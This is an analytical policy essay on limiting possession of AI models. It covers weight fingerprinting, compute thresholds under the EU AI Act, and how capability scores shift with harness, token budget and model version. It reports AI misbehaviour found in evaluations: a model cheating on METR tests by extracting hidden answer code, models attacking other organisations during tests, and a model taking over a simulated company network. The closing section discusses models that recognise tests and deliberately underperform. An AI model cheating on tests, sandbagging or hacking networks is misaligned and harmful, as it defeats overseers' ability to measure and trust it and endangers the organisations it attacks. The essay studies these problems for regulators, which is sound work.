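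It is also unclear how to count the training compute of merged models. People often combine several models by taking a weighted average of their weights, which needs almost no compute. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can estimate how much each parent contributed, given a list of candidate parents. The creator of a model called Monarch-7B published its proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But knowing the proportions doesn't settle how to count the compute. Suppose someone merges two lightly modified versions of Llama 2, each trained with about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding their totals gives 1.7 × 10^24, which is above the treaties' threshold, but most of that sum is Meta's original training run counted twice. A rule would have to count a shared ancestor's training only once.

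Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, because the student model contains none of the teacher's weights. Such a comparison could trace R1's 32-billion-parameter student to the Qwen model it started from, but not to R1.

A file can be derived from a known model even if a test finds no match. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, although SOLAR's developers had built it from Mistral 7B's layers. Zhang and Goldstein's test identified which layers the developers had used. Bin Adil and Aamir also warn that someone determined to hide a model's origin can evade tests like theirs.

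### Who supplies the reference copy

All these tests need something to compare the file with. Di Ferrante could check the leaked LLaMA because Meta had given official copies to people outside the company. HonestAGI could compare Pangu with Qwen because both companies had published their weights. If someone stole a closed model, only its developer would have the original, so an inspector would need the developer's help to identify the copy.

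Developers would be reluctant to hand their most valuable file to a government office, where someone could steal it. Depositing a fingerprint of the model would be safer. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool stores a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes for each model, made up of samples of its weights and summary statistics. A developer could deposit the fingerprint and the compute figure when it finishes training, and inspectors could check suspicious files against the collection.

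Depositing fingerprints would work only if developers were honest. A developer that wanted to hide a model could deposit nothing, or the fingerprint of a different model, and nobody would notice unless inspectors had watched the training or examined the real weights. A match also proves only which model the file came from, and the compute figure attached to it is still the developer's own claim. A developer in a country outside the agreement would have no duty to deposit anything, so inspectors could identify its models only if it had published the weights.

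### Testing a file of unknown origin

A capability test requires no reference copy or training record, and its result applies to the model tested, whether the holder stole, merged or distilled it. People who downloaded Miqu tested it before anyone outside Mistral could be sure what it was. According to The Decoder, it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most of these early tests.

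To test a model, the inspector needs access to the file and enough chips to run it, which for 70 billion parameters at two bytes each means at least two H100s. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can check a 7-billion-parameter model against known models in about two minutes on an ordinary laptop. It would make sense to run this comparison first, since the inspector can look up earlier test results if the file matches a known model, and to save the chips for files that match nothing or that someone has modified.

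Miqu's early testers also had an easier job than an inspector would, because they used general benchmarks that anyone can download. Testing an unfamiliar model for dangerous abilities takes specialised tasks and skill in drawing those abilities out.

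## The EU AI Act: a compute presumption that capability findings can override

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses both kinds of trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the capabilities of the most advanced models. The developer can dispute this, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can treat a model trained with less the same way. The act regulates providers, meaning those who develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name. It doesn't limit who may possess a model, but it shows how a law can start with compute and use evidence about capability to correct the result.

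### The presumption and how to overturn it

The act's strictest duties for model providers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks competently. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that are specific to the most advanced of these models. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers.

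According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials should judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. The act leaves the Commission to specify those tools. In the meantime, classification depends mostly on training compute, because a model above 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

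Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 52 AI Act*, a law firm's copy of the text). The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the act, tell providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, so a notification may be due before the model exists.

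A provider can use the notification to argue that its model is an exception. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should supply benchmark scores or, if the model isn't finished, forecasts of them. The European Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe. That would be a sensible rule for a possession limit too, since anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. The provider has to carry out all its duties while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end, but it can reopen the case if the facts change.

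The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. Later criteria include benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

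The number of users is a reasonable criterion for a law about markets. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists reach, scalability and scaffolding (another word for a harness) as ways a less advanced model can pose a systemic risk. The number of users matters less for a possession limit, because a single holder can do serious harm with a dangerous model that nobody else uses.

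### What counts towards 10^25 FLOP

The European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (text or other material that a model produces for training). Providers must include the compute used to generate synthetic data they discarded as well as data they kept, but they can leave out publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Every operation counts equally, whatever its number format, which avoids the problem with Miotti's 32-bit definition.

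A hypothetical company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. It then uses a 400-billion-parameter model to generate 3 trillion tokens of training data. It keeps the best tenth, doesn't publish it, and fine-tunes the smaller model on it.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Generating the material | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) | 2.4 × 10^24 |
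| Fine-tuning on the best tenth | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^11) | 0.13 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.09 × 10^25 |

The company has to notify the Commission. If it had to count only the material it kept, the total would be 8.8 × 10^24 and the presumption wouldn't apply.

Under the guidelines, the total excludes the compute used to train any teacher model in distillation. The student in the earlier example therefore counts as 4.1 × 10^25 operations in Europe, whereas the American export rule would have counted it as 1.21 × 10^26. The exclusion spares developers from finding out how much compute another company used, but it also lets a developer put most of its compute into a teacher and release only the student.

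For a merged model, the guidelines count the compute that went into the combined weights. If two of the source models share an ancestor, the guidelines don't specify whether its compute counts once or twice.

Providers may estimate training compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. For a model near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that margin can decide whether the presumption applies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, and an honest estimate of that size is compatible with a true figure of 1.26 × 10^25. Post-training could also move the model past the threshold. If it added the usual 1 percent, the total would stay just below 10^25, but if it added 14 percent, the largest share Heim and Koessler found for a language model, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25.

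For models well above the threshold, others can easily repeat the compute estimate when the developer has published the inputs. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts Meta's largest Llama 3 model at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Meta's own figure.

The Commission also uses compute to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. Capability can override this figure too. A model that only transcribes speech is exempt even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP can be covered.

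Two examples in the guidelines show that compute and file size can rank models differently. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another with only 600 million parameters is above it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. An inspector with only the two files would probably expect the larger model to be covered.

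### The one-third rule for modified models

A company that significantly changes the generality, capabilities or systemic risk of someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission treats the change as significant when it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, and it wanted to treat large and small models alike. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would instead have set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

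A third of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. To use that much, a company would have to train the model on another:

(1.27 × 10^25) ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 5.2 × 10^12 tokens

That is 5.2 trillion tokens, compared with the 41 billion that the MIRI draft's limit on post-training would allow.

Companies that don't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it use a fallback figure, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. Someone retraining Miqu, the leaked Mistral model with 70 billion parameters, could have used the lower figure, which allows about 80 billion tokens of training. The draft treaties give no fallback figure for a model whose training record is missing. Choosing between the EU's two figures still requires knowing whether the original counts as a systemic-risk model, which the holder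 of an anonymous file may not be able to find out.

The one-third rule also addresses part of Heim and Koessler's objection to counting post-training, because almost nobody who fine-tunes a model has to remeasure and report compute.

The drawback is that changing what a model can do takes far less than a third of the compute used to train it. Alibaba used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the Qwen model that became R1's 32-billion-parameter student, so DeepSeek could have used about 1.2 × 10^24 before it counted as the provider of a new model. It used at most 2.5 × 10^21, over 400 times less. The s1 team used about a hundred-thousandth of the permitted amount. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Because the figure is only indicative, the Commission could still find that a smaller modification had changed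 a model significantly, but it would need evidence about the model's capabilities or risks.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The threshold hasn't changed since the act passed. In July 2026 the EU amended the act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment. The European Commission's copy of Article 51, updated to July 27, still gives the threshold as 10^25 and marks no amendment. The article lets the Commission change the threshold without a new act when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date.

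Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to the market.

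The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety and security, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, says the security requests went to leading AI laboratories. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests, after both companies admitted that their models had attacked other organisations during tests. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reported that the Commission had questioned the two companies.

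These requests check whether providers are carrying out their duties, but don't change which models the strictest rules cover. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a model below the threshold being designated or of a successful challenge to the presumption. A challenge could have happened in private, because the evidence would include trade secrets. There is therefore little practical evidence of how well either way of overriding the compute figure works.

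### The dispute over using compute first

Heim and Koessler support putting compute first because a regulator needs a simple way to pick out the few models that merit a more accurate but more demanding examination. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. They think compute suits this role because it is easy to measure, known before training, open to outside checks and hard to manipulate. A developer might lower a model's score on one benchmark without making the model much less capable, but using less compute with the same training method would generally make it weaker.

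Developers change their training methods, however. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in a 2024 paper that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, so a compute threshold may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure of risk, but they reply that Hooker pays too little attention to its limited role as a filter and misdescribes the laws that use it. They also expect any weakening of the relationship to be gradual.

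Hooker's point about change looks stronger now that DeepSeek has turned V3 into R1 with little extra training. But a compute threshold can be a useful filter even if it ranks models badly, as long as few dangerous models fall below it. The evidence from DeepSeek suggests that more will do so if the threshold stays where it is.

Even so, it isn't clear that the EU should lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that as computing gets cheaper, smaller companies can afford to train models above a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. They put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million in 2024 and cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost about half as much in late 2026. Lowering the threshold to catch efficient models would bring in still more of these companies. Heim and Koessler suggest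 adding other measures, such as capability tests or the number of users, much as Annex XIII does.

Pistillo and colleagues give a legal reason for putting compute before capability evaluations. They argue that policies referring broadly to "advanced systems" or "systems with dangerous capabilities" leave their scope unclear, and that a compute threshold can clarify it. They don't consider compute a precise measure of harm, so they want the threshold to trigger evaluations and other scrutiny, with a procedure for updating the threshold.

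The case for evaluations is that a clear rule can still be wrong about a particular model, and only testing that model can reveal the mistake. Heim and Koessler accept that capability is a better guide to risk than compute, but they reject evaluations as a first filter because evaluations are harder to carry out and come too late to guide precautions during training. The timing objection has little force for models that people already hold. The difficulty objection still applies, because testing every model in circulation would take an enormous amount of skilled work.

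### How many dangerous models two stages catch

Some invented numbers show what a compute filter gains and loses when capability tests follow it. Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. The compute threshold selects 100 models, including 15 of the dangerous ones. Testers then examine those 100 and catch 80 percent of the dangerous models among them. The share of all dangerous models they catch is:

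(15 ÷ 20) × 0.8 = 0.6

The tests catch 12 of the 20 dangerous models. Three pass, and five are never tested because they are below the threshold. Suppose also that the tests wrongly flag 20 percent of the harmless models. The table compares this case with four variations.

| Case | Models tested | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models that pass the tests | Dangerous models never tested | Harmless models flagged |
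|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 100 | 12 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
| Tests catch every dangerous model they examine | 100 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Lower threshold selects 400 models, including all 20 dangerous ones | 400 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 76 |
| No compute filter | 1,000 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 196 |
| Better training methods leave 10 dangerous models below the threshold | 100 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 18 |

Better tests can't catch more than 15 models, because they don't help catch the five below the threshold. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold will miss more models, even if the tests stay just as good.

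Besides saving testers' time, the filter makes a flagged model more likely to be dangerous. With it, 12 of the 29 flagged models are dangerous, or about two in five, compared with 16 of 212, or about one in thirteen, when testers work without it. This matters especially for a possession limit, where false alarms do much more harm than under a reporting rule.

In this example, designation is the only way to reach the five models below the threshold. It depends on someone suspecting a particular model and persuading the Commission to act. That is most likely when a model is popular or does well on public benchmarks, and least likely when a small group has secretly trained it for one harmful purpose.

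Bad tests would do less harm under the AI Act than under a ban. The Act's duties apply to all 100 models above the threshold unless a provider successfully contests the presumption, so the three dangerous models that passed the tests would normally remain subject to incident reporting and security requirements. If a government banned only the models that failed the tests, people could keep those three without restriction.

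### From providers to holders

A possession limit would have to cover holders that the AI Act leaves out. Someone who downloads Llama and keeps it on a disk is not a provider under the act. Neither is the website that hosts the file, since the European Commission treats the developer who uploaded it as the provider. A thief who runs a stolen model in private hasn't put it on the market. The act's definition also excludes models in research or development that are not yet on the market, although the Commission counts internal use as putting a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

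The act's remedies also work through the provider. In September 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI could comply by switching off access to a model on its own servers. A developer of open weights could take down the download page but couldn't retrieve copies people had already made.

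Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has warned that highly capable models could fall into the hands of terrorists. cash.ch also quotes her as saying that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. The act's security duty may help prevent theft of such a model, but it doesn't bind someone who already has a stolen copy.

A wrong presumption also does much less harm under the AI Act than it would under a possession ban. The provider of a harmless model has to pay for evaluations, paperwork and security until the Commission accepts its arguments, but it can keep the model and sell access to it. A hospital that held a banned model might have to stop using it while it contested the ban. It would also struggle to make its case, because the developer has the information about architecture, training data and forecasts that the Commission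 asks for. A provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider a designation, which would be a long time for a hospital to go without software it relied on.

The definition of high-impact capabilities would also need to change. The European Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time and says the required level will rise as they improve. This keeps the Commission focused on the newest risks, but a model that can help someone break into a hospital's network can still do so after a better model comes out. A possession limit would need a fixed description of the dangerous ability, which governments could revise if defences improved.

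Designation would be easier to adapt to possession limits than the compute presumption, because a holder often can't work out a model's training compute but can look up whether its name is on a published list. A government could use compute to decide which new models to test first, then restrict possession only of the models it had tested and named. Developers or officials would need to supply fingerprints with the names so that inspectors could recognise renamed copies. A model distilled from a listed one would need its own test and entry, because its weights wouldn't match the original's.

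## One model, several scores: test results from 2026

A government that bans named models needs test results that others can reproduce. Three results from 2026 show how much a score can depend on the tester's choices. The testers published their methods, but the scores reported for the same model still differed enough to fall on both sides of a plausible threshold.

### Whether cheating counts as success

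Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains how the evaluation group METR measures the length of task that a model can complete. METR gives the model more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the 50 percent time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

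In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or breaking the task's rules. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

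| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The second interval extends to more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

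If a possession limit covered every model with a horizon above 20 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be allowed under METR's usual method and banned under the other two, but 20 hours lies inside both published intervals. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks. That may well be right, but it is an expert's overall judgement and doesn't provide the figure needed to apply a numerical threshold in law.

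How cheating should be scored depends on which danger the limit is meant to prevent. If the danger is a model that can do weeks of AI research on its own, cheating should count as failure, because a model that steals the answer hasn't done the research. But a model that gets into a hidden part of the test has shown some hacking skill, and counting that as failure could hide the skill if the limit is meant to prevent hacking. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so two testers with the same file and scoring rule could still get different horizons.

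### What the harness lets a model remember

The second case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games. The model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The games show unusually clearly how much a harness can affect a model's score, though they don't measure the hacking ability that led OpenAI to rate its GPT-6 Astra model as Critical.

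ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, a process called compaction. ARC Prize tested the model with each harness at six reasoning-effort settings.

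| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

A tester using the Standard harness couldn't have closed the gap by raising Astra's reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Astra's best run in the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000, than its best run in the Standard harness, at about $26,000.

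OpenAI had described the mechanism in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

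ARC Prize concluded that the Standard harness measures how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize will publish both scores, but readers can easily mix them up. TNW reports that Astra's score of 99.9 percent was widely shared alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness, and admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. Astra's score on the Standard harness was 62.7 percent.

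A possession limit should use the more favourable harness, because people who hold a model can run it with any software. Someone with the weights could probably reproduce the adapter's main advantage without OpenAI's help, because they would run the model on their own chips and could save everything it wrote, including the reasoning that OpenAI hides from its customers. An inspector who tested only with a neutral harness might rank models fairly but underestimate what all of them can do.

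### Two versions under one name

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the simulated network attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. AISI couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended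 networks, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint hadn't been able to complete Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change its estimates, even without a new release.

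The shared name caused confusion outside AISI too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some people who saw little difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partner companies in April was much stronger at exploiting software weaknesses.

A list of banned models that named only "Claude Mythos Preview" would have the same problem. It would need to identify the exact file behind each test result. The provenance tests that trace a copy to its source might not be enough, because they can match a copy equally well to two versions of one model. An inspector would then not know which version's result applied.

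### How many runs a 50 percent threshold needs

If a government banned possession of any model able to finish The Last Ones in at least half of its attempts, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint would be legal at 30 percent and the newer one illegal at 60 percent. But ten attempts are a small sample, so a model's success rate over a very large number of attempts could be well above or below its test result.

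The table gives 95 percent intervals for four results. Each interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), though AISI later reported 3 of 10. The figure for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes from TechInformed.

| Model | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
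|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Only Kimi K3's interval lies entirely below 50 percent, and none lies entirely above it. A model with a true rate of exactly 50 percent would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about 17 percent of the time, so neither Mythos result shows whether that checkpoint is over the threshold.

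Even the improvement from three to six could be luck. If two equally good models finished nine of twenty attempts between them, their results would differ by at least three in more than a third of cases. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it was stronger.

More attempts would help. The number needed to distinguish a true rate p from the 50 percent threshold is approximately:

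n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) ÷ (0.5 − p)]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false difference to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The formula gives 47 attempts for a true rate of 30 percent, 194 for 40 percent and about 780 for 45 percent, so models close to the threshold take by far the most attempts to classify.

The computing would usually be affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that an attempt at a single hacking task, limited to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. An attempt on a whole network may cost more, but even at $200 each, 47 attempts would cost $9,400. The greater difficulty is that all 47 would be on the same network. A model might do well there because its training happened to cover that kind of software, and testers could find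 that out only by trying it on other networks. Experts have to build each network, and AISI had two.

The rule would also have to set how many attempts a model gets. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent has a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. A criminal who could tolerate one failure might therefore treat it as working half the time. On a network with active defenders, though, a failed first attempt might alert them and make the second harder.

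### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models get almost everything right. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks is nearly saturated. AISI reports that Mythos Preview, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

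A saturated test can still support a fixed threshold. If models become dangerous once they solve 80 percent of the tasks, a rule set at 80 percent correctly covers a model that solves all of them. But the test becomes inadequate if the government needs to raise the threshold. If companies improved their defences so much that only exceptionally strong models remained a threat, those models and merely good ones would all score close to 100 percent, so no pass mark could separate them.

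Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview looked alike at first because many of the benchmarks used to compare them were close to saturated. When Epoch AI added newer, harder benchmarks, Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead, although the margins of error overlap.

On some tests, the highest possible score is well below 100 percent. ExploitGym, a newer benchmark, tests whether models can take over programs by using 898 real software weaknesses, but its creators estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of these weaknesses allow a takeover. A government that didn't know this and set the threshold for limits at 75 percent would clear every model, however good it was at hacking.

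Replacing a saturated test also changes the threshold. AISI plans to build networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, and finishing half of the attempts on one of those would be much harder than on The Last Ones. If the government switched networks but kept its 50 percent mark, it would relax the limit without changing the number in the law. It would also have to retest the models it had already classified, since their old results would no longer be comparable.

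### What longer runs and better tools add

No tester can try every way of getting a model to perform its best, so a low score may reflect the test more than the model's ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes how to check for this by plotting the success rate against the number of tokens the model has used. If the curve is still rising when the token budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

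*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic recent measurements. It tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, giving them much more inference compute than usual and letting them submit an answer up to 999 times. The table combines some of its results with AISI's figures for hacking tasks, OpenAI's for memory settings, and the s1 team's for light fine-tuning.

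| Change | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | AISI's shorter hacking tasks, newest models | Horizon rises from about 2 hours to 14 |
| 1 million to 10 million tokens | FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | +11.7 points |
| 64,000 to 5 million tokens | Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | +11.9 points |
| 16 million to 30 million tokens | SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | +0.3 points |
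| 16,000 to 10 million tokens | HealthBench, medical questions | +0.3 points |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | ARC-AGI-3 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% to 38.3% |
| Training on 1,000 examples | AIME 2024, Qwen model with 32 billion parameters | 26.7% to 50% |

Some of these figures are rough. The FrontierMath result rests on 12 problems, and the gain varied widely from model to model. AISI's horizon here is the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. The 14-hour figure is longer than the longest task in the set, which takes 12 hours.

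Larger budgets also had less room to raise scores on some benchmarks than on others. Testers already give models large budgets on SWE-Bench Pro, so doubling the budget added little. On HealthBench, scores levelled off early. AISI suggests that extra running time helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. Hacking clearly allows such checks, but planning a biological experiment may not, because a model working only on a computer can't find out whether the experiment would work.

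On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they didn't. They also counted a task as solved if any submission was right. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. Accepting any correct submission makes sense for hacking, where an attacker can usually see which attempt worked, but it would overstate how useful a model is to someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

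Testing a model with too small a token budget mainly underestimates its ability to do long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week's work. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded zero success for every model, including the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint.

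### A model cleared last year

Suppose a government bans models that succeed at a set of hacking tasks at least 30 percent of the time. Suppose also that in 2025 a tester gave a model 2 million tokens per attempt, found a success rate of 5 percent, and cleared it. With 50 million tokens, the same model might reach 30 percent. AISI uses these numbers to illustrate the danger of testing with small budgets. The model's holder would then be breaking the law, even though the file had not changed.

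AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so in this example each one adds about 5.4 points. If that continued, the model would reach 50 percent at around 660 million tokens. A rule that specifies a success rate without a token budget therefore doesn't define a threshold.

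The trend can't continue indefinitely, and older models seem to benefit less from extra running time. The two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off sooner than their successors. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds that performance eventually levels off for models from every release period. A weak model that had stopped improving by the end of its test is unlikely to become dangerous if someone runs it for longer. The more worrying case is a model that was among the best when it passed and was still improving when the tester stopped.

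A clearance should therefore record which file, harness and budget the tester used, and whether the success rate was still rising at the end. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would be large enough to show that a model has stopped progressing to harder tasks. But a success rate that levels off in one harness might rise again in another. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 came largely from a harness that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, which more tokens wouldn't have restored.

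These gains are also a problem for compute thresholds, which, as Ansari notes, don't account for how long anyone runs a model. With a capability threshold, the tester can at least repeat the test with a better harness. The government's options after a new result depend on who has the weights by then. If only the developer has them, the developer can stop offering the model. If the developer published them after the model was cleared, the new result may come too late because, according to Barnett, releasing a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse.

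### Models that score below their ability

In the cases so far, models scored below their ability because testers put in too little effort. A model can also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately score low. Extra attempts don't correct for this. If a model that can succeed 60 percent of the time holds itself to 20 percent, 47 attempts will give an estimate fairly close to 20 percent.

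GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating tended to raise its score, so it isn't an example of underperformance. But METR also observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment, and a model that can recognize a test could deliberately underperform on it.

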